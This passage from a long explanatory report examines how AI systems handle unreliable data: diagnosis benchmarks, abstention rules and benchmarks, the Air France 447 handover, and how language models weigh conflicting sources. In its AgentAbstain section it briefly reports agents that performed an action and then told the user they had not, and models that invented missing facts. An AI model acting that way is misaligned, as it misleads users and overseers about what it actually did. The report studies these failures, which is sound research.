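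The comparison with physicians was unfair because all 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and they weren't allowed to use search engines or other references. The journal also picks cases for their difficulty and teaching value. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the simulation couldn't measure how often a system would diagnose a disease the patient didn't have. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) adds that free-form test requests are harder for clinicians to audit than choices from a fixed list.

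*Science* published an updated version of the study in October 2026. The system solved 83% of the journal cases, while physicians solved 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. References helped the physicians considerably, but they still scored far below the system. On a separate set of US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Сизов (2026) reported in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the panel added a further gain. The best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The comparison still left out specialists and medical teams, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation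 can't establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Models did worse on ordinary hospital records, though the models tested were smaller. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, turned 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain into a similar exercise and tested ten models with downloadable weights on 400 of them. The best model was correct on only about half of the visits, although the newer models could still be more accurate than physicians doing the same task. The models missed between 24% and 45% of time-critical conditions, such as heart attacks and torn aortas.

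The model with the highest average score, Qwen3.8-27B, also spent the least on tests, a median of $105 per patient, but it missed 30% of the time-critical conditions. A related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, missed the fewest, 24.5%, and spent $374. Another model spent $419 and missed 40%, so spending alone did not prevent misses. Overall accuracy gives a missed heart attack the same weight as missed heartburn. A proper value-of-information calculation would assign a far larger loss to missing the heart attack, which would justify more tests when a heart attack is possible.

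Two other papers, both from 2026, tried to make the choice of tests more systematic. *GraphDx* had a program score the evidence and plan tests using a map of diseases, findings and costs, while language models handled the conversation. Success rates rose from 50–68% to 79–93%, and test costs fell by 20% to 54%. *CDPR* trained a single small model to choose examinations and found that it beat groups of deliberating models on average accuracy and cost. Each round of deliberation tended to add confirmatory tests. Microsoft's panel may have avoided this because it includes a role for vetoing wasteful tests. On *CDPR*'s hardest data set, however, a larger model that ordered more tests was more accurate, at 34% against 30%.

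### When the purchased reading may be wrong

Most of these methods assume that a purchased measurement is correct. In the POMDP of Aronsson and colleagues, paying for a measurement reveals its exact value, and the program can't take the same measurement again. The diagnosis simulations don't test whether a player notices that a laboratory has mixed up two samples.

This assumption does little harm if the errors in use resemble those in the training records. A model trained on real blood tests learns how well such tests, with their ordinary noise, predict disease. The assumption fails when the error is new, for example because an instrument has lost its calibration since the records were made, or when repeating a doubtful test would be the best use of the money.

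If the control program from the start of this section treats a source as perfect, it will value the report at 60 and pay 20 for it. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the report adds just 8, so the program ends up 12 worse off than if it had started at once. If the source is no better than a coin toss, following it loses 5 on top of the 20 paid for the report.

Checking a source before buying its report can be worth paying for. Suppose the source is equally likely to be 90% or 50% accurate, and its report costs 20. Its expected accuracy is 70%, which makes the report worth 21 and leaves an expected profit of 1. If a calibration test could show which kind of source it was, the program would buy the report only from the more accurate one. It would gain 27 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 13.5. The test raises the expected profit from 1 to 13.5, so it is worth 12.5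 even though it gives no information about the conditions the source reports on.

Some medical benchmarks partly drop the assumption by letting a test return nothing. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses 1,834 emergency visits for abdominal pain, and a system that orders a test with no recorded result still pays for it. Wu and colleagues apply the same rule. This covers missing results but not wrong ones, which are harder to spot because they may look normal.

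The general POMDP, which is older than active feature acquisition, drops the assumption completely by giving each possible reading a probability in each state of the world. A standard example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra used in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998). A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening that door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates which door the tiger is behind 85% of the time.

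A player who trusts the first sound completely opens a door at once and loses 7.5 on average, including the penalty for listening. In a single round, the best plan is to keep listening until one side has produced three more sounds than the other, which gains about 5 on average.

Noise can also change which measurement is best. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010), Golovin, Krause and Ray showed that a standard greedy method that comes close to the best plan when test results are exact can do very badly when they are noisy. They designed a different greedy rule that provably stays competitive with the best plan even with noisy results.

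Repeated listening works here only because the errors in the sounds are independent. If every later sound repeated the first, the player would stay 85% sure. Opening a door would then lose 6.5 on average, so the player should walk away if that is allowed.

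## What should a system do when no better data can be had?

A system that can't get better data can abstain, choose an action that works tolerably well in every plausible case, or switch to a fallback. The best choice depends largely on what happens if the system does nothing. If a chatbot declines to answer a question, the user can look elsewhere, but if an autopilot switches off in mid-air, someone has to take over flying the aircraft immediately.

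### Chow's rule

In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to name one. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs d. If the program's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. The program should therefore answer only if 1 − p is no greater than d, which means:

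p ≥ 1 − d

If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as declining to answer, the program should answer only when its estimated chance of being right is at least 90%. Raising this threshold usually makes the answers more accurate but lowers coverage, the share of cases the program answers.

The rule also shows how a scoring system can encourage guessing. A test that counts only correct answers gives "I don't know" the same score as a mistake, so d is 1 and guessing is always the better strategy. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) notes that most tests of language models reward guessing over abstention. Its test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

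A fixed d is a simplification. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that when a declined case goes to another decision maker, the result of the whole system is what matters. Suppose a human reviewer is right 95% of the time and the time spent counts as a loss of 0.05 per case, so d is 0.10. A program whose confidence is 80% should pass the case on. But if the case file is missing a page that the reviewer can't get either, the reviewer may be right only 70% of the time. That raises d to 0.35, so the program should answer the case itself.

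### Why bad data undermine the rule

Chow's rule works only if the program's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers it rates 90% likely are right 90% of the time. Degraded data tend to worsen calibration, because developers usually set and check the probabilities on ordinary data.

For example, suppose two sensors are each right 90% of the time in clear weather, with independent errors. Both report an obstacle to which the program had assigned a probability of 50%. The odds rise to 81 to 1, or about 99%. In fog, each sensor is right only 60% of the time, so the correct odds are 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If d, the loss from declining to answer, is 0.10, a program that still uses the clear-weather figures will answer, because it calculates an expected loss of about 0.01. The true expected loss is 0.31, about three times the loss from declining. With the correct probability, the program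 would have abstained under the same rule.

Missing data can have the same effect. If a credit-scoring program replaces a missing income with the average, the applicant looks ordinary and the program's confidence may hardly change. Developers can reduce the problem by testing a program on deliberately degraded data and calibrating its confidence separately for each condition, such as fog. They can also make it abstain when an input is unlike anything in those tests, but this protects only against degradation the program can detect.

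### How well language models abstain

If a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight, a reliable model should ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, because of problems such as missing facts, false premises and events too recent for the model to know about. Abstention was almost perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

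Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is a training reward that favours confident, definite answers. An instruction describing when to abstain helped and caused few needless refusals.

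In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often models detected a missing fact and how often they abstained from answering. The models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. Extra training on such questions raised the rate for one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from 21.1% to 63.6%. Judging by its reasoning, the trained model detected the problem in 77.8% of cases, so it still answered at least 14% of the questions despite detecting that something was missing.

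The proposed remedy trains the model to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it is not. After this training, models abstained in nearly all the cases where they had detected missing information. However, the method teaches models to abstain only when a question is unanswerable. On answerable questions, the correctness part of the reward gives −1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model that has all the facts but can't solve the problem does better by guessing.

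Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models abstained less reliably when a question lacked necessary information than both people and versions of the same models without reasoning training. The comparison somewhat favoured the people, who had seen examples of questions with and without enough information and only had to choose between two labels. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. Rewarding them for stopping there improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%.

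Giving a model documents can also make it abstain less, as Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context*:

| Model | Questions declined without documents | Questions declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents didn't contain enough information. Gemini 1.5 Pro could usually identify these cases, matching human judgements on 93% of 115 test examples. A system that declined to answer in all such cases would lose some correct answers, because models got 35% to 62% of these questions right, mostly from memory.

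Joren and colleagues therefore combined a judgement of whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question with the model's own confidence, and made the system decline to answer when the combined score was too low. Among the questions the system did answer, the share it got right rose by 2% to 10%, although one combination of model and question set showed no gain. They count a document as sufficient even if the answer it gives is false, so this check can't stop a model from repeating what a dubious document says.

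Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *ERA* that a single confidence figure can't show whether a model is unsure because it has no evidence or because its memory strongly contradicts the documents. ERA measures the evidence from memory and from the documents separately, and trains the model to decline only when neither contains the answer. In those cases, the training ranks "I don't know" above even a correct answer, to discourage lucky guesses.

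A system that abstains often may still be poor at judging when to abstain. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about concepts that don't exist. Gemma 3 made up answers 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%, but the models that declined these questions most often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts.

Newer models still differ widely. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an updated version of the factual test described above, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The gap implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. The share was also low, at 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low share doesn't require much knowledge. These questions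 test what a model remembers, so the results may not carry over to questions with missing facts.

### Agents that act before they abstain

An AI agent that abstains only after doing something irreversible can cause as much harm as one that doesn't abstain at all. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. One task in each pair contained a reason not to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. An agent passed a pair only if it completed the sound task and declined the other, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

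| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Conflicting evidence was the hardest problem, where the agents passed an average of 28% of pairs, and missing tools were the easiest, at 67%. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. The agents were no better at abstaining from tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than from tasks that only asked for a report.

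Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent can avoid this error by making every check it can before the first irreversible step, such as confirming that a new seat is available before cancelling the old one. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents carried out the action and then told the user they had not.

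### Choosing without a known probability

Sometimes a system can't give a single probability, only a range. The control program in the earlier example gains 100 if it starts a process in good conditions, loses 200 if it starts one in bad conditions, and gets nothing if it holds off. If p is the probability of good conditions, starting is worth 300p − 200 on average. Suppose the program's sources are so poor that p could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

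The worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best option for the true value of p.

| Option | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.9 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −50 | +70 | 50 |
| Hold off | 0 | 0 | 70 |

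A system using the worst-case rule holds off, because starting could be worth −50. With the minimax-regret rule it starts, because the greatest possible regret is 50 for starting and 70 for holding off.

The worst-case rule guarantees a minimum expected value, which matters when a loss would be ruinous or when an opponent, such as a forger, can influence the conditions. Its weakness is that the decision depends only on the worst case. If p lay between 0.66 and 0.99, starting would have an expected value between −2 and +97, and a system following the rule would still hold off.

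Minimax regret counts missed gains as well as losses, so it leads to less cautious choices. But it can favour an action whose expected loss may be substantial, and adding an option that it doesn't favour can change its result. Suppose the program could also sell its raw materials, gaining 130 in bad conditions and losing 70 in good ones. Selling is worth 30 if p is 0.5, so the greatest regret of starting rises to 80. The greatest regret of holding off stays at 70, and that of selling is 120. The rule now favours holding off, although the values of starting and holding off haven't changed.

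The result also depends on how the designer defines regret. The table compares each option with the best choice for someone who knows p. Someone who knew the actual conditions could do better. If regret is measured against that person's choice instead, the greatest expected regret is 100 for starting and 90 for holding off, so the rule selects holding off.

A designer can sometimes avoid the disagreement by adding a more cautious action. Suppose a small trial batch gains 40 in good conditions and loses 30 in bad ones. Its expected value is between 5 and 33 across the range, so it ranks above holding off under the worst-case rule. Its greatest regret is 37, the lowest of the three actions, so it also ranks first under the minimax-regret rule.

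### Air France flight 447

Switching off a function works best as a fallback when the system can do without it, as the 737 MAX can do without MCAS. But when an autopilot is switched off, someone must take over its work immediately.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the plane was over the Atlantic when the captain left two copilots in charge of the cockpit at about 2:02 UTC. At 2:10:05, the speed readings became incorrect, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the system reacted as designed when it rejected the air data, disengaged the autopilot and automatic thrust, and reduced the protections against unsafe flight.

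The copilots' control inputs destabilised the aircraft. When the captain returned about a minute and a half later, the aircraft was in a stall, meaning its wings had lost much of their lift. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings failed, and everyone on board died. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It also reports that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were deficient and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash.

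Rejecting the airspeed data on flight 447 was reasonable. On the A321 that left Bilbao in 2014, the computers instead kept using readings from two frozen angle-of-attack vanes and pushed the nose down. But flight 447's fallback was weak because it gave the crew a harder task with less help. When an autopilot disconnects, pilots can tell that the automation has stopped, but not which readings are wrong or which procedure to use. The BEA found that the crew never connected the lost airspeeds with the correct procedure and never recognised the stall. Its 41 recommendations covered pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design, among other subjects.

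The airspeed readings also disagreed only temporarily. A fallback could therefore, in principle, briefly hold the nose angle and engine power that pilots use when airspeed is unreliable, while the crew works out what has failed. This would be safe only if the remaining instruments were sound and the aircraft was flying steadily when the fault began.

### When handing over to people is unsafe

In Chow's terms, handing control to a person is worthwhile only if the person is likely to do better than the system in the time available. Suppose a car is moving at 30 metres per second when its main camera fails, and the driver needs eight seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take control. The car will travel 240 metres in that time, so the system must be able to steer and brake with its remaining sensors until the driver is ready, and to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond.

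Human reviewers can also be overloaded when there is no emergency. If a program handles 10,000 cases a day and refers 20% of them to five reviewers working eight hours each, the reviewers have 72 seconds per case. Lowering the program's confidence threshold would send them fewer cases and give them more time for each, which could reduce the total number of errors even though the program itself would make more.

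If a system rarely abstains, few of its mistakes reach a reviewer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians abstained more often on harder questions, but the two models that agreed best with them never abstained. A clinic that sent cases to a physician only when the model abstained would have sent none with either model.

Designers can make a handover to a person safer by starting it when the data first become doubtful, while the system can still do the task. The system should also show which readings it has rejected and what it is still controlling. The person still needs regular practice at the task, because a reliable system rarely gives them a chance to do it.

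## How well do language models weigh the documents they are given?

A language model that answers from web pages has to judge whatever the search returns, from an encyclopedia article to a joke on a forum. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the short answers that a model writes above the search results, told some users to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. According to *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), the model had apparently taken Reddit jokes and satirical articles at face value. To study this judgement by itself, researchers give a model the documents directly, with no way to search for more evidence.

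### Britannica and fan fiction

For the SMeL Test (Synthetic Media Literacy Test), Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write documents in the style of seven sources: *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site, and rambling texts with no named source. The documents covered invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so no model could already know the answers. In one pair, an encyclopedia article states a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a short story about a family seeking care for a son puts it at $9.5 billion.

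Each document came with a web address, and the instructions told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. There were three tasks:

- Answer a question when the only relevant document is unreliable. The right response is "I don't know".
- Answer a question on which a reliable and an unreliable document disagree.
- Write a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, leaving out anything found only in the unreliable one.

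The table gives the error rates when the unreliable document was a text with no named source and, in the second and third tasks, the reliable one was in the style of Britannica.

| Model | Unreliable document only | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
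| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

These results are for models from mid-2025, which newer models have since replaced. Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested Claude 3.7, o3-mini and smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families. Within a family, larger models were not clearly better.

All the models could correctly say which sources were better when asked. This knowledge had some effect on their answers, since o3 nearly always chose Britannica when the two documents disagreed. But when the bad document was the only one with an answer, o3 repeated that answer every time, no matter how poor the source was.

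Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models did better in general, but in the table the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3) have a consistent advantage only on contradictions. In summaries, o3 used the unreliable text about twice as often as GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall, but in one case it wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source", then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

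Another test used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with a contradictory detail added to each, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic contradictions. Gemini's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%, but nearly all of these errors were refusals to choose. Gemini's response to a request to explain one refusal described the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still gave no answer.

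### Names and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed differences in writing style to measure the effect of a source's name alone. They showed models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. Each table carried the name of an invented source:

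- a government agency, such as the civil registry of a made-up place
- a newspaper, with a name based on real US titles
- a person, with a common American first name and surname
- a social media account, such as @GrantedMortal7505

A model's preference for a source is the change in an answer's probability when the sources' names are added. Suppose a model gives one date a 50% probability without names, and 65% when a government agency supports it and a social media account supports the other date. Its preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this change over 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because a table's position can also affect the answer.

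In one test of 13 models with downloadable weights, 11 favoured both governments and newspapers over both individual people and social media accounts. Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then people and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found, in 670,000 trials with 13 models, that a source's popularity changed answers more than its reliability did, although both effects were small.

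Schuster and colleagues do not present this ranking as the correct one. A civil registry is a good source for a date of birth, but an agency may be a poor source on its own failures. The effect of repetition is harder to defend than the ranking. The table shows how far answers moved, on average, when a social media claim that competed with a government agency's claim had more support.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift |
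|---|---|
| Same table twice, from one account | 30.0 points |
| Same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| One table, with two accounts named above it | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. But a second copy from the same account adds no new information, just as a sensor that relays another sensor's signal adds none. The second and third cases contain the same evidence, so most of the effect came from seeing the text twice rather than from having a second source.

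To correct this, Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. A smaller part of the training kept the copy's answers close to the original's when nothing was repeated. In a comparison of government sources with unnamed ones, the training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources.

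The correction also worked on kinds of source not used in training. But Schuster and colleagues tested it on only one model, which had to choose between two answers without reasoning step by step. Deleting duplicates would also have solved the problem in this test, but that is harder on the real web because sites reword what they copy.

### Track records

A source's past accuracy is usually better evidence of its reliability than its name. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether newer models use sources' track records. In their scenarios, two observers disagree about a fact, and one has a better record of reports that later checks confirmed. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. If a model always sides with the observer who has the better record, the swap changes how often it chooses each observer by 100 percentage points.

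The table also shows the effect of separately varying whether the reports were independent of each other or traced to a common origin.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
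| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models in the table could identify which observer had the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use this information. GPT-5.4 made little use of it but responded strongly to whether observers were independent, while GPT-6 Sol relied heavily on the record and responded little to independence. Always following the better record is not enough to make a model a good judge of evidence, because the observer with that record may only be passing on another observer's report. Changing the order of the text shifted the choice of an older model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 44 points. When the scenario included a trusted check that settled the matter, all six models were right at least 96% of the time.

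Some models also make little use of an explicit reliability figure. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source that the prompt described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Qwen followed the wrong answer in 27.3% of cases at a stated reliability of 20% and in 25.9% at 90%, while Gemma's rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. Following a 90% source can be sensible even when its answer turns out to be wrong, but Qwen's nearly constant rate is harder to justify.

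Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, studied small reasoning models by adding hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions. A professor's hint had the largest effect, while a friend's and a dog's had nearly the same effect as each other. For questions with four options, Bayes' rule gives the correct response to a hint. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by:

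3r / (1 − r)

At a reliability of 25%, this is 1, so the hint should have no effect. At 0%, a model should rule out the suggested answer. Yet Qwen and Gemma models became more likely to choose the suggested answer in both cases. They did move away from an answer when told in the hint that it was wrong, so they could use explicit negative information but failed to infer it from the source's accuracy.

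### The user, the document and the model's memory

A document can also conflict with what a model learned in training or what its user asserts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these conflicts in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They asked 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic, then added right or wrong answers attributed to a user, a document or both.

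Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The later stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, strengthened this preference for documents. It nearly disappeared when the assertions were written to fit the context of each question instead of just stating an answer.

Li and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable". When a model's own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct one from a user or document 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the question set and the source. But when its own answer was right, it resisted a wrong one only 31% to 41% of the time.

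Training can make models more accurate when they are given wrong assertions, but less accurate when the assertions are right. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on ordinary questions and another on questions with a mixture of right and wrong assertions. When the assertions in the test were wrong, the second copy answered correctly 51.7% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the first. When the assertions were right, the second copy scored 89.6% and the first 96.7%. These figures imply that the mixed training improves overall accuracy only if more than about 19% of assertions are wrong, so a model that reads a carefully checked database might do better without that training.

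### Conflicting pages from the web

Real web pages combine these problems. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues built CONFACT, a data set drawn from claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages among Google's top ten results for 611 of the claims, and human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287 of them. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's remarks about Islamist terrorism. Mehr News Agency repeated it, while the BBC reported Pogba's denial.

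About 80% of the 611 claims are false, so a program that always answers "no" is right about 80% of the time. Taking a majority vote among the retrieved paragraphs did no better. The table therefore uses the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to performance on true and false claims. The credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news outlets.

| Use of credibility ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
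|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove pages from low-rated sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Rank paragraphs by relevance plus credibility | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describe each source to the model when it answers | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Ranking by credibility made the results worse because the most credible page may not contain the evidence needed to check a claim. A single score also leaves out much of what is known about a source, which may be why a written description worked better, though the gains were only about two points.

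People found these conflicts difficult too. Annotators trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that MBFC had flagged. In a small test, four language researchers were right only about half the time, partly because they often answered "unsure". The MBFC ratings raised their accuracy by less than one point.

A system can also report a disagreement without settling it. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ConfRAG, a set of 1,814 real questions with an average of 9.58 web paragraphs each. The paragraphs openly contradict each other on 57.2% of the questions. A model has to group the paragraphs by the answer they support, cover all the answers, and give the reasons behind each one. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both fell well short on these tasks. A report of this kind is useful to a person who can weigh the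 reasons, but a program that must act still needs to choose one answer.

### Rating news sites

If models can rate sources accurately, developers could use the ratings to decide which documents to show. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the results with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against published standards.

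The models correctly identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites, but they also rejected many reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Among the sites NewsGuard considered reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues suspect that the training text often combined right-wing language with misinformation, so the models learned to associate the two.

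In a smaller experiment, 50 people without special training and a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps to rate Italian news sites. On the 27 sites that both groups could assess, the agents identified every unreliable site but struggled with reliable ones, while the people's ratings showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. Both groups put factual accuracy first. After that, the people gave more weight to tone and writing quality, while the agents gave more weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, which professional fact-checkers also examine.

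Loru and colleagues argue that models rate sites by matching words and reputations, without examining evidence. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Their best evidence is that models did almost as well with only a site's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini had 0.79 and 0.77. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) also found a correlation of 0.88 between a model's trust in news brands and MBFC's ratings, but it covered only eight brands.

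One reply is that a rating can be useful however the model produces it. Someone who trusts the BBC because of its name hasn't examined the evidence either, and algorithms that estimate reliability from past agreement don't assess an article's reasoning. If a model's ratings match those of experts, a developer can use them to screen far more sites than the experts could read. Loru and colleagues themselves accept that their findings don't make models useless for this work.

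This reply holds for sites similar to those in the test, but not when a site's reputation no longer matches its content, for example because a new owner has taken over or a forger has copied a well-known brand. A new site has no reputation to recall, so the model must rely more on how the page looks and reads. A model's agreement with experts is also less impressive if it learned their published ratings in training, because it is then partly repeating them.

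If unreliable sites are uncommon, most rejections will be mistakes, just as most alarms for rare sensor faults are false. For example, if 5% of sites are unreliable, a model that catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 32% of the reliable ones rejects about seven reliable sites for every unreliable one.

### Acting on a judgement

A model can misjudge a source, or judge it correctly and then fail to use that judgement. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* separated these two failures, according to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026). The second failure is the main problem in the SMeL Test and in the track-record experiments. Schuster and colleagues found a milder version of it. When asked directly which source was more credible, models usually stated a stronger preference than their answers showed, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the stated preference was the opposite of the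 one in their answers.

Training may be part of the cause. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models learn from huge collections of text that mostly do not record where each document came from, so the models get little practice connecting a claim with its source. Guo and colleagues tested another possible cause by training a very small model on an artificial task. When they rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a useless one, it became more responsive to the useless one as well. Training a commercial model to please its users could have a similar effect, but Guo and colleagues did not have access to the training records needed to check this.

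General warnings do little to close the gap. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which asking a model to assess its documents' trustworthiness before rewriting an answer raised the score only from 85.03 to 85.19. Guo and colleagues found that explicit warnings not to trust a source weakened its influence but did not remove it. Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition also helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences.

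More specific instructions can work better. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen models an organised record of the evidence, then added a rule for weighing it. Compared with the record alone, the rule increased the effect of swapping track records by 39.2 and 47.2 points in two 27-billion-parameter models, but a 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable gain. Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only from its own knowledge, and it then kept correct answers against wrong assertions 56.5% of the time, up from 45.3%. That instruction doesn't help when the answer is only in the documents.

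A developer can also have the model rate each source first, then use a program to remove the worst ones before the model answers. This should prevent many of the errors in the SMeL Test's first task, because the models could already identify the bad documents. The CONFACT results suggest keeping such a filter narrow. Ge and colleagues warn that strict filtering can remove the misleading pages a model needs to see to recognise a false claim. The filter can safely remove fan fiction, but a partisan newspaper may be worth keeping, with a description of its record beside the text.

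## Do AI agents look for better evidence when they need it?

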